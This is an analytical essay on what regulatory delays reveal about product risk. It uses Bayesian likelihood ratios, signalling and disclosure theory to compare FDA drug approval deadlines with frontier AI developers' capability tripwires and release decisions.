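# When regulatory delays signal risk: gates, tripwires and pauses in drug approval and frontier AI

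## What regulatory friction is and how a delay can carry information

Regulatory friction is any rule or commitment that makes releasing a product slower or more costly. Governments create much of it. For example, an American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Companies also create some themselves, as when an artificial intelligence (AI) developer promises to withhold a model if tests show that it could help a novice build a weapon. Both kinds of friction delay products, and people outside the process often take the delay as a sign of danger. Whether they are right depends on what caused the delay.

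Suppose two products each reach the market six months late. The first belongs to a class in which every product waits six months (a uniform delay). The second belongs to a class in which most products go straight through, but a reviewer held this one for six months because a test flagged it (a triggered delay). Both makers lose six months of sales, and their customers wait equally long. Someone who hears that the first product was late learns nothing about it, because every product in its class waits as long. The second delay is evidence of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test flags safe products, which can't be worked out from the length of the delay.

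### Gates and tripwires

A gate is a point that every product must pass before it goes further, whether or not anyone has found danger. A tripwire is a finding named in advance, such as a dangerous capability, that triggers a restriction when someone observes it. Gates tend to produce uniform delays and tripwires tend to produce triggered delays, but there are exceptions. Reviewers at a gate may hold one application much longer than another, and a tripwire so sensitive that every product sets it off is in effect a gate.

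The best-known gate is premarket approval by the FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States. Under this rule, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence and agreed. Congress has built up the agency's powers piece by piece since the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 (Congressional Research Service, 2013). The FDA does little testing itself. According to its *Development & Approval Process*, the company runs laboratory and animal tests, then trials in people, and the agency reviews the data. The FDA then either approves the application or sends a "complete response letter", which turns it down in its present form. Official review time includes only the time the FDA takes to review the application and issue its decision, not the years of trials beforehand. The review clock is the period within which the agency undertakes to decide. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue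 in *An FDA for AI?* that the main costs of this kind of gate lie in the earlier experiments, and that it differs from other barriers to entry because it links compulsory testing to a veto.

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art. All three companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies linking what a model can do to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Much of the content of these frameworks is if-then commitments. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a commitment that if a model has capability X, the tripwire, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if necessary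 to meet that requirement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

These frameworks also contain a gate, because a developer has to decide whether to release each model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this decision as a loop in which developers reassess the risk after adding safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, they add more safeguards, halt the release, or recall a model already on the market.

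Any method of choosing which products to hold back will make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm delays a safe product, and a miss lets a dangerous one through. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call approving a bad product a Type I error and rejecting or delaying a good one a Type II error. Their example of a miss is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed a doubled rate of heart attacks and strokes. Their example of a false alarm is beta-blockers, heart drugs that critics say reached American patients too late, though they know of no study confirming the critics' estimate of the deaths caused by the delay.

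Crude tests lead to both mistakes. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Such a rule will cover some harmless large models and miss some dangerous smaller ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong.

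### How far a delay should move an estimate

How much an outsider learns from a delay depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a dangerous product is to be delayed than a safe one. Doctors use the same quantity to interpret test results. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, illustrate it with smoking and obstructive airway disease. Among patients with the disease, 28.4% had smoked at least 40 pack-years (packs per day times years), compared with 1.4% of patients without it. The ratio is about 20, so such a history is strong evidence of the disease. A history of 20 to 40 pack-years was about equally common in the two groups, at 16.9% and 16.7%. That ratio is 1.01, so a doctor learns almost nothing from such a history about whether a patient has the disease.

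Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new estimate. In words, the odds of danger after hearing of a delay equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In symbols, with *D* for dangerous, *S* for safe and *L* for late:

$$\frac{P(D\mid L)}{P(S\mid L)}=\frac{P(L\mid D)}{P(L\mid S)}\times\frac{P(D)}{P(S)}$$

Odds are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

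Suppose that 10% of the products in some class are dangerous. If every product is delayed, both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are 1, so the ratio is also 1 and the estimated chance that a delayed product is dangerous stays at 10%.

Suppose the uniform wait is replaced with an alarm that stops 80% of dangerous products and 5% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio for a stop is 80/5, or 16, so odds of 1 to 9 that a product is dangerous become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. An on-time release lowers the original 10% probability to about 2%, because 20% of dangerous products and 95% of safe ones are released on time, a ratio of about 0.21.

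A different alarm stops 95% of dangerous products and 60% of safe ones. It misses fewer dangerous products, but its likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so a delay raises the estimated chance that a product is dangerous from 10% to about 15%.

| | Uniform wait | Sharp alarm | Loose alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous products delayed | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of safe products delayed | 100% | 5% | 60% |
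| Likelihood ratio of a delay | 1 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Chance of danger, if delayed | 10% | 64% | 15% |
| Chance of danger, if released on time | (none are) | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Safe products delayed per dangerous one | 9 | 0.6 | 5.7 |

The bottom row shows the burden, which is the number of safe products held up for each dangerous one caught. Out of 1,000 products, the sharp alarm holds up 80 dangerous ones and 45 safe ones, a burden of about 0.6. The loose alarm holds up 95 dangerous ones and 540 safe ones, a burden of about 5.7. The burden is the inverse of the updated odds that a delayed product is dangerous (for the sharp alarm, the odds are 16/9 and the burden is 9/16, or 0.56). So for a given share of dangerous products, a delay should worry an outsider more when the alarm holds up fewer safe products per dangerous one caught.

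In the row above it, a product that gets past the loose alarm is *safer* than one that gets past the sharp alarm, 1.4% against 2.3%. So nearly all the information the loose alarm gives outsiders comes from the releases. Many AI capability tests probably work this way. Karnofsky points out that developers mostly run tests much easier than the feared task, such as asking questions about biology instead of testing for actual help with a weapon. A model that does badly on the easy test almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but one that does well may still be nowhere near it. Karnofsky's earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment also describes developers leaving a "buffer", so that safeguards come in when a model is merely close to the tripwire. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes a triggered delay weaker evidence that the model has the capability.

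The share of dangerous products an alarm catches is therefore useless on its own. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its result on any particular model is no evidence of whether that model is safe. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt is already strong evidence of safety.

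Kaur also shows that a clean result can be weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. A test of 520 prompts might be meant to distinguish a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does so once in 2,000. If no harm appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was the more harmful one would lower that to about 8%, so a release based on that test should provide little reassurance.

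The probability that a delayed product is dangerous depends on how common dangerous products are, as well as on the likelihood ratio. Reading a ratio of 16 to mean that a delayed product is 16 times likelier to be dangerous than safe is an error that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes a real murder case, with details altered, in which police found a zipper pull in the defendant's yard that matched the victim's jacket. The likelihood ratio was 101, but the state held some five million matching pulls, and the odds that this one came from the jacket were about one in five million. The same problem arises with delays when danger is rare. If one product in 1,000 is dangerous, the sharp alarm raises the probability that a delayed product is dangerous to only 1.6%, and it delays about 62 safe products for each dangerous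 one.

In practice, outsiders aren't given the 80% and the 5% and have to estimate them. Cuellar's 101 rested on a guess about how many non-matching zipper pulls existed, and an estimate for a regulator or an AI developer can be just as unreliable. Making one requires finding out which products were dangerous, including those released on time.

### Deterring applicants and buying time

Besides informing outsiders, a delay can deter careless applicants and allow time for testing. Either effect may justify a delay even if its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, which means outsiders learn nothing from it.

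The clearest account of deterrence comes from academic publishing. Economics journals often take three to six months to give a first answer, although a referee needs only hours to read a paper, which spends most of that time waiting. Azar (2005), in *The Review Process in Economics*, argues that this wait may be useful. Submitting costs an author almost nothing, while Azar puts the lifetime value of an article in a top-ten journal at about $37,000 in extra salary, and at about $21,000 for the next tier. Authors therefore have good reason to try a top journal even when they are likely to be rejected. The wait discourages this because a rejected paper loses months before it can go to a more suitable journal. On those figures, with Azar's discount rate of 6% a year and no fees, an author sure of acceptance in the second tier but with a 5% chance in the first stops trying the first once the wait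 exceeds about eight months. If the chance is 10%, the author will accept a wait of up to about a year and a half.

Deterrence of this kind changes the odds *before* any delay. If a uniform wait drives away half of the dangerous products and none of the safe ones, the dangerous share falls from 10% to about 5%. Every remaining product is then a better bet, but the wait still gives no help in telling one from another. And the effect depends on applicants knowing roughly how good their products are. If the wait discourages good and bad alike, the share stays at 10% and there are simply fewer products. There is some reason to worry about this with drugs: Chorniy and Bailey found fewer drugs in development in the disease categories where FDA review takes longer. (That is a correlation, and difficult diseases might well produce both.)

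In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does can submit it, run another public experiment, or give up. The regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products but cannot screen out those just below its standard. Higher submission costs can let more bad products through, because the regulator takes a firm's willingness to pay them as a sign of quality and approves more readily. Firms with the most promising products also tend to submit earliest, while the others experiment for longer or withdraw. Time spent before submission can therefore be informative even when the same rule applies to every firm and no warning has been triggered.

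As for buying time, Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, treat approval as a decision that a regulator cannot easily take back. The regulator should approve only when the product's benefits outweigh both its harms and the value of waiting for more information. That second quantity shrinks as evidence comes in. In their model the remaining uncertainty about a drug's benefit after time *t* is

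$$V(t)=\frac{1}{1/s+t/\sigma^2}$$

where *s* is the uncertainty at the start and σ² the noise in the data. With both set to 1, uncertainty falls from 1 to 1/2 in the first period, then to 1/3, then to 1/4, so early months of testing are worth more than late ones. Evidence of danger arrives differently. Benefits show up gradually, while a serious harm may appear as a single sudden event after a long quiet stretch, and a short wait can easily end before it.

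Time spent this way may eventually inform outsiders too, through the test results. In a related model, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, show that a regulator with stricter standards than the firm's leads the firm to run more experiments than it otherwise would. Doctors and patients can use the results even if the approved products are hardly any safer on average.

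So an uninformative delay can still be well worth having. Suppose every product waits six months while reviewers run the sharp test from the example. During the wait, an outsider should assume a 10% chance that any given product is dangerous. Among the products that pass, the chance is 2.3%. If the reviewers do no testing during those six months and the wait deters nobody, the chance stays at 10%.

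## Why the cost of a delay matters, and why it discourages detection

Outsiders rarely know how often a developer's tests raise false alarms, but they can often estimate what a delay costs. If a company gives up $100 million in sales to hold back a product, it presumably has a reason. The theory of costly signalling explains when that inference is sound.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the theory for hiring. Employers can't see how productive applicants are, so they look at education. Suppose half of workers produce 1 and half produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, so *y\** must be above 1. The more productive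 ones acquire it if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing.

An education requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1 but costs the productive workers more. Signalling can leave everyone worse off. Without it, employers would pay all workers the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive get 2 minus an education cost of 0.75, or 1.25.

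### What a developer's delay reveals

A delay can carry information in the same way if it costs a worried developer less, on balance, than a confident one. Take a developer that thinks its product is dangerous with probability *p*. Releasing a dangerous product would cost the developer itself *H*, through lawsuits and lost customers. Delaying costs it *D* in lost sales but brings publicity worth *B*. Assume also that the delay removes the danger, because the developer uses the time to fix the product. It will then delay only if

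$$pH > D - B$$

If *H* is $1 billion, *D* is $100 million and there is no publicity, a delay implies that the developer put the chance of danger, *p*, above 10%. If the publicity is worth $60 million, the delay implies only that *p* was above 4%. If it is worth more than $100 million, the developer would delay even a product it thought perfectly safe. This is a real possibility when the stated reason for a delay also advertises the product, as with Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

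The 10% threshold depends on the assumption that delay removes all of the danger. If the extra time removes only half of it, the developer saves half of *pH*, and the threshold doubles to 20%. A developer that expected the extra time to remove none of the danger would have no safety reason to delay, however worried it was.

Outsiders also have to know *H*, because the developer's choice depends on *p* times *H*. For a developer with $5 billion at stake, the same $100 million delay shows only that *p* was above 2%, so a delay is weaker evidence of danger when the company has more to lose. A company whose losses could never exceed $80 million, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, would not pay $100 million to delay even a product it knew to be dangerous. Its on-time releases therefore provide no reassurance.

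The argument so far concerns what the developer believes. How strongly a delay indicates that the product is dangerous also depends on the developer's test. Suppose that one product in ten is dangerous and that a developer with *H* of $1 billion uses the sharp alarm described earlier, which stops 80% of dangerous products and 5% of safe ones. An alarm raises *p* to 64%, and a clean result lowers it to 2.3%. If the net cost of delay is between about $23 million and $640 million, the developer delays after an alarm and releases after a clean result, so the likelihood ratio of a delay is 16. If the cost is below that range, the developer delays every product and the ratio is 1, and if it is above the range, the developer never delays. Within the range, a higher cost doesn't make a delay stronger evidence, just as a longer education requirement doesn't sort workers any better. A high cost does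 help outsiders who are unsure about *H* or *B*, because it rules out more innocent explanations.

### Who bears the cost

To infer a party's belief from a delay, an outsider must consider what that party itself stands to lose. If a government orders a developer to hold back a model, the developer may lose $500 million, but an outsider can't infer the officials' belief from that figure, because they don't lose the money. Their *D* is the criticism they will face for a needless delay, and their *H* is the blame they will face for a disaster. Officials who regard the blame as 50 times worse than the criticism will order a delay whenever *p* is above 2%.

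*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models the FDA as an agency that guards its reputation for protecting consumers. Caution can benefit such an agency greatly. Observers attribute much of the wider discretion the FDA received in 1962 to its refusal to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects abroad. Delay can also harm the agency, especially when organized patients are demanding a drug, as people with AIDS did. On this model, an FDA delay is better evidence of official concern when patients are pressing for approval than when nobody is, regardless of the manufacturer's losses.

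A delay that would have happened anyway also reveals little. Suppose a developer won't have enough computers to serve customers for another three months. If it announces a three-month delay for safety, it gives up no sales, so *D* is zero and the slightest worry or a little favourable publicity is enough to justify the announcement. To find the true cost, an outsider would have to know when the product would otherwise have come out, and often only the developer knows that.

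### Why costly delays discourage testing

In the calculation so far, the developer already had an estimate of the danger. But the cost of delay also affects whether the developer runs the test that would improve that estimate.

Suppose the sharp alarm costs $2 million to run, one product in ten is dangerous, and publicity is worth nothing. A developer that releases without testing expects to lose 0.1*H*. If it tests, the alarm goes off for 12.5% of products (8% that are dangerous and 4.5% that are safe), and each of these costs *D*. Another 2% of products are dangerous but pass the test, and each of these costs *H*. In millions of dollars, testing is the cheaper course if

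$$2 + 0.125D + 0.02H < 0.1H \quad\text{or}\quad H > 25 + 1.5625D$$

Voluntary testing pays only if *H* is above about $181 million when *D* is $100 million, or about $338 million when *D* is $200 million. The test itself accounts for only $25 million of either figure. The rest is the lowest *H* at which the developer would act on an alarm, because a test is worthless to a developer that would ignore the result. An alarm raises *p* to 64%, so a developer facing a $100 million delay will act on it only if *H* is above $156 million.

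The table applies this to a developer with *H* of $1 billion.

| Cost of delay | Testing pays only if *H* is above | What a developer with *H* of $1 billion does | Chance that a delayed product is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $56 million | Delays every product without testing | 10% |
| $100 million | $181 million | Tests, and delays after an alarm | 64% |
| $200 million | $338 million | Tests, and delays after an alarm | 64% |
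| $500 million | $806 million | Tests, and delays after an alarm | 64% |
| $700 million | $1,119 million | Releases every product without testing | (none are delayed) |

In the top row, a delay costs so little that a developer with much to lose finds it simpler to delay every product than to find out which ones need it. In the bottom row, the delay is so expensive that the developer prefers not to know which products need one.

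Costlier delays are therefore more credible, but they also give developers more reason not to test. If *D* rises from $100 million to $200 million, every developer with *H* between $181 million and $338 million stops testing, so there are fewer delays for outsiders to learn from. Those developers then release all of their dangerous products, which raises their dangerous releases from 2% to 10% of their output.

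Publicity has the opposite effect. With *D* at $100 million and *B* at $60 million, testing is worthwhile once *H* exceeds about $88 million. So praising companies for holding products back makes each delay weaker evidence of danger, but also makes companies more willing to test.

The dollar figures are illustrative, but published economics describes the same problem. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) models firms that decide how much to learn about their products' risks. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers whatever the firms know, but firms learn more when they may withhold bad results, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In the example above, if publishing an alarm cost the developer another $50 million in reputation, *H* would have to exceed about $259 million, rather than $181 million, for testing to pay.

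Polinsky and Shavell find the same conflict whether firms pay nothing for the harm they cause or pay only if negligent. Under strict liability, a firm pays whether or not it was careless, so it no longer cares whether consumers learn the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), concludes instead that voluntary disclosure leads people to acquire too much information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they know. The paper distinguishes mere foreknowledge, which helps one party to a sale get a better price, from information that raises the value of the thing sold, and this distinction may explain part of the difference. A test that leads a developer to repair a dangerous product provides the second kind of information, so too little testing seems the more likely problem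 with such products.

### Compulsory tests, outside testers and rules for rivals

Making the test compulsory may change very little by itself. For example, a developer with *H* of $150 million and *D* of $100 million would not test voluntarily. If the law requires it to run the sharp alarm and the alarm goes off, the developer expects to lose $96 million by releasing the product (64% of $150 million) and $100 million by delaying it, so it releases. The test has an effect only if the result reaches someone who can act on it, such as customers, a court or a regulator with a veto.

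Carpenter and Ezell argue that compulsory testing and a veto reinforce each other. A regulator that decides whether to approve a product needs reliable results, so it has a reason to check how firms run their tests, and its veto gives it the power to do so. By contrast, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results on powerful AI models but gave nobody a veto based on them.

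Compulsory testing also works only if outsiders can see that a test has taken place. With drugs this is fairly easy, as Carpenter and Ezell point out. A company must register a drug with the FDA before trying it on people, and the trials involve hospitals and outside statisticians. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone else knowing. It can also choose a test that seldom raises an alarm. A test that catches 20% of dangerous products satisfies a rule that only requires testing, and is much less likely to cause an expensive delay than one that catches 80%.

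Using outside testers takes the decision away from the party that would pay for the delay. But a tester that loses nothing from delays also loses nothing from false alarms. Suppose it replaces the sharp alarm with the loose one, which stops 95% of dangerous products and 60% of safe ones. The share of all products delayed rises from 12.5% to 63.5%. If developers must obey the alarm but can refuse the tester, one with *D* of $100 million will now let the tester in only if *H* is above about $689 million. Outside testing is therefore most useful where developers can't refuse it, or where the tester has some reason to keep false alarms down.

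Binding rivals equally can reduce *D*, because part of the cost of a delay is the customers who go to a competitor in the meantime. If this accounts for half of a $200 million cost, a rule that also held rivals back would reduce *D* to $100 million, and testing would be worthwhile for developers with *H* above $181 million. But a shared tripwire holds rivals back only if their products set it off too. A developer whose model fails the test still loses customers to one whose model passes, or to one in a country without the rule. Making every developer wait equally long would prevent that, but the delay would then carry no information about risk.

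### When silence is bad news

Buyers might solve part of the problem themselves by treating an unpublished result as a bad one. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the reasoning with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may withhold it, fully or partly, but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven. Because the seller knows that buyers will reason like this, he discloses the exact number even without a law requiring him to.

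*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies similar reasoning to anyone who selects evidence to influence a decision, including a firm dealing with its regulator. If reporting is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator should assume that any withheld evidence is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to report everything.

These conclusions depend on outsiders knowing that the firm has evidence to withhold. A developer that says nothing about danger may have bad results or may never have tested. Suppose half of developers run the sharp alarm. Those with clean results publish them, while those with alarms say nothing and release anyway. Out of 1,000 products, 100 of them dangerous, the silent developers, including those that never tested, release 90 dangerous products and about 473 safe ones. A product from a silent developer therefore has a 16% chance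 of being dangerous, compared with 10% for all products. If everyone were known to have tested, silence would mean an alarm and the chance would be 64%. If only one developer in ten tested, it would be about 11%.

A developer whose test raised an alarm can stay silent and look the same as one that never tested. A public register of tests would make this harder, even if it listed only the tests and not their results. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) makes a related point about drug research. In its model, a firm can keep its data private without changing the outcome, provided that it can prove whatever it chooses to reveal and the regulator can see how long the research lasted. But a register also makes silence after a test more damaging to the developer, which discourages voluntary testing, so it would work better where testing is compulsory.

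Penalties for silence also have limits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) describes a model in which companies must disclose low quality, but the authorities catch only some of those that don't. Because the penalty grows with the seriousness of the offence, the worst companies disclose, while those just short of the standard stay silent and pass for better ones. If danger tests worked the same way, companies would disclose the most alarming results but hide moderately bad ones.

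Grossman's argument also requires claims that are easy to check. Anyone can count apples, but the claim that an AI model is "safe" is harder to verify, like another of the paper's examples, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Grossman suggests warranties for such cases. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who won't guarantee it against breakdown arouses suspicion. A developer that promised to pay for any harm would raise its own *H*, which makes testing more worthwhile. The promise is worth less for a catastrophe, since the damage could far exceed everything the company owns.

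Buyers can encourage testing with rewards as well as suspicion. If they paid $5 million more for a product with a clean result, testing would be worthwhile once *H* exceeded about $127 million instead of $181 million.

### Waiting as a screening device

A wait can affect which products developers submit even when it reveals nothing about those products. Slow replies from economics journals, for example, discourage authors from submitting weak papers. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) give the general condition for this effect in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. Writing about welfare, they use "ordeal" to mean a burden with no value of its own that people must bear to qualify for a benefit, such as a tedious administrative procedure. If one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10, an ordeal that takes away 11 units deters the second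 person but not the first.

An ordeal can benefit even the people who go through it. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, the government wants to help a low earner without tempting a high earner to work less and claim the same payment. Limiting how much a recipient may earn hurts the low earner slightly but hurts an impostor much more. The government can therefore raise the payment from 1.25 to 1.575 without attracting the impostor, and the low earner is better off. Similarly, if a wait drove away most dangerous products, a regulator could impose fewer requirements on the rest.

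A restriction must burden impostors much more than the people it is meant to serve, and a uniform wait may not do that. The ordeal in the 100-and-10 example sorts people by how much they stand to gain. A wait costing $100 million would likewise keep out a product worth $90 million and let in one worth $1 billion, but the more valuable product may well be the more dangerous one. The wait screens out danger only if makers of dangerous products expect to lose more from it than other makers do, for example because they fear that testing during the wait will expose them.

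Carpenter notes that delay costs larger firms less relative to their assets, and that holding up a single product can cripple a start-up. A delay may therefore mainly screen out small companies, whether or not their products are dangerous.

### Approval as a decision when to stop

Premarket approval changes a firm's incentive to test, because the firm may not sell a product it hasn't tested. The expense and delay of testing may still discourage the firm, but it then usually abandons the product rather than selling a dangerous one.

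Henry and Ottaviani analyse this as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. The firm and the regulator start with a shared estimate *q* of the chance that a product is good, and research moves it up or down. The firm pays for the research and profits from approval whether the product is good or bad. The regulator gains *G* from approving a good product and loses *L* from approving a bad one. Research continues until *q* reaches either an upper limit, where the regulator approves the product, or a lower limit, where the firm gives up.

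If it had to decide at once, the regulator would approve any product for which *q* was at least

$$\hat q=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a bad product does three times as much harm as a good one does good, this threshold is 75%. A firm that controls the research and may apply only once will stop as soon as *q* reaches 75%, because further evidence could only hurt its case. Suppose half of products are good and research costs almost nothing. Every good product is then approved, but so is one in three bad products, and a quarter of approved products are bad.

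A regulator that can send the firm back for more evidence will insist on more than 75%, because it doesn't pay for the research. The firm responds by giving up sooner on products that start badly, because success now costs more. Both sides are therefore better off if the regulator commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, so that firms persist longer with doubtful products.

As noted earlier, a regulator stricter than the firm makes the firm test more, but this holds only for products that do well. The higher standard also leads the firm to test products less if they do badly at first, and some of those would have turned out to be good. Henry and Ottaviani find that society can do better by leaving more control to the firm when research or waiting is expensive enough, while a regulator that commits to a standard does best when both cost almost nothing.

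In their model, the approval standard depends only on *q* at the moment of decision, not on how long the research took. So two products that started with equal prospects are equally likely to be bad when the regulator approves them, even if one took a year and the other took six years. The longer wait reflected mixed evidence, which better evidence had offset by the time of approval.

Other versions of the model lead to a different result. In Carpenter's, waiting becomes less valuable as the agency learns, so the agency can accept a somewhat higher apparent danger later. Henry and Ottaviani also describe work by McClellan in which the best policy is to lower the standard after bad results so that the firm doesn't give up. In both cases, a product that took longer could be riskier when approved than one approved without delay.

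Approval time also depends on which company applies. In Carpenter's model, companies that submit many products can expect quicker approval, even if their safety record is below average, because the agency is less uncertain about them. The first drugs for a disease also get approved faster than later ones, even when the later ones are known to be better, because patients push less hard for new drugs once they have a treatment. A new company's drug may therefore spend longer under review than an established company's without being any more dangerous.

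## Drug review deadlines: does time under review predict later harm?

If reviewers spend longer on the drugs that worry them, the drugs that took longest to approve should do the most harm once they are on sale. Researchers can check this in the US, where public records show when the FDA approved each drug and what warnings or withdrawals followed. The results are harder to interpret because the FDA has had a target date for almost every new drug since 1992. An approval in the tenth month may mean that the reviewers had settled their doubts, or only that they had reached the deadline.

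### The 1992 Act and its clock

The deadlines come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Before then, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and reviews averaged more than 29 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Under the Act, drug companies would pay fees so that the agency could hire more staff, and in return they and their patients would get quicker decisions.

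Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) describe the FDA's review deadlines in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*. By 1997 the FDA was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority drugs improve significantly on existing treatments or treat a disease that has no satisfactory treatment. When Congress renewed the Act in 1997, the goal for standard drugs fell to 10 months, phased in by 2002.

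A drug stays under review if the FDA misses its deadline. The pressure falls on the agency, which could lose the fees if it misses its goals. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million a year that the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. The agency can meet its goal by either approving or refusing an application.

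The current goals, which run to September 2027, are still 10 months and six months. But the FDA now counts them from the filing date, 60 days after the application arrives, so a company waits about 12 months for a decision on a standard drug and eight for a priority one.

### Why approvals bunch before the deadline

An application decided one day late counts as a missed deadline, the same as one decided a year late. The incentive to finish is therefore strongest just before the deadline and falls afterward.

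For example, suppose a regulator values approving a good drug at 1 and approving a bad one at −3, and thinks a particular drug is 80% likely to be good. Approving it now is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. If deciding after two more months of study would be worth 0.3, the regulator waits. But if those two months would take it past the deadline, and missing the deadline carries a penalty of 0.15, waiting is worth only 0.15, so the regulator approves the drug. Once the deadline has passed, the penalty no longer affects the choice. Waiting is worth 0.3 again, so a drug with exactly the same evidence stays under review.

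Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found this pattern in the records of 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month, relative to a common baseline. For priority drugs under the six-month goal, the estimate was 2.1 in the fourth month, 17.5 in the sixth and 1.5 in the eighth. Before the Act, the estimate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

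For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the goal was 12 months (11.7, against 0.4 in the tenth). After the goal changed to 10 months, the peak moved to the tenth month (7.8). The drop after the new deadline was less sharp and not statistically significant. Still, renewing a law does not by itself resolve reviewers' doubts about a drug two months sooner, so the deadline must have determined the timing for many drugs.

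An outsider can learn only a limited amount from a drug's approval date, because so many approvals come close to the deadline. In March 2008 the FDA's Douglas Throckmorton said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma reported in *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Suppose it approved 80% of safe drugs then, and every harmful one. An approval at the deadline would multiply the odds that a drug was harmful by only 1/0.8, or 1.25. More recent figures suggest that many approvals still come close to the deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs, which matches the current deadlines.

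### The 2008 study and the dispute over its data

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined whether drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have severe safety problems after they went on sale. They defined such a problem as a withdrawal for safety reasons or a later boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. They found these problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. According to CTV News, the near-deadline group included the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol, all of which later left the market.

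The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, also rejected the idea that deadlines lead to premature approvals. "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," she said, adding that the agency could always refuse.

That July, Carpenter published revised figures, the raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted that the team had omitted four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA's own records "missed a whole bunch". In the new figures, which KFF Health News reported, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Rounded to whole drugs, that gives:

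| | Severe safety problem | No severe problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline | 13 | 75 | 88 |
| Approved at another time | 11 | 215 | 226 |
| All drugs | 24 | 290 | 314 |

Of the 24 harmful drugs, 13 (54%) were approved near the deadline, compared with 75 of the 290 others (26%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.1. Of all the drugs, 7.6% were harmful. Learning that a drug was approved near the deadline raises its estimated chance of being harmful from 7.6% to about 15%, and learning that it wasn't lowers the chance to about 5%. Those two percentages differ by a factor of about three, which is more than the likelihood ratio, because they compare near-deadline drugs with the rest rather than with the average for all drugs.

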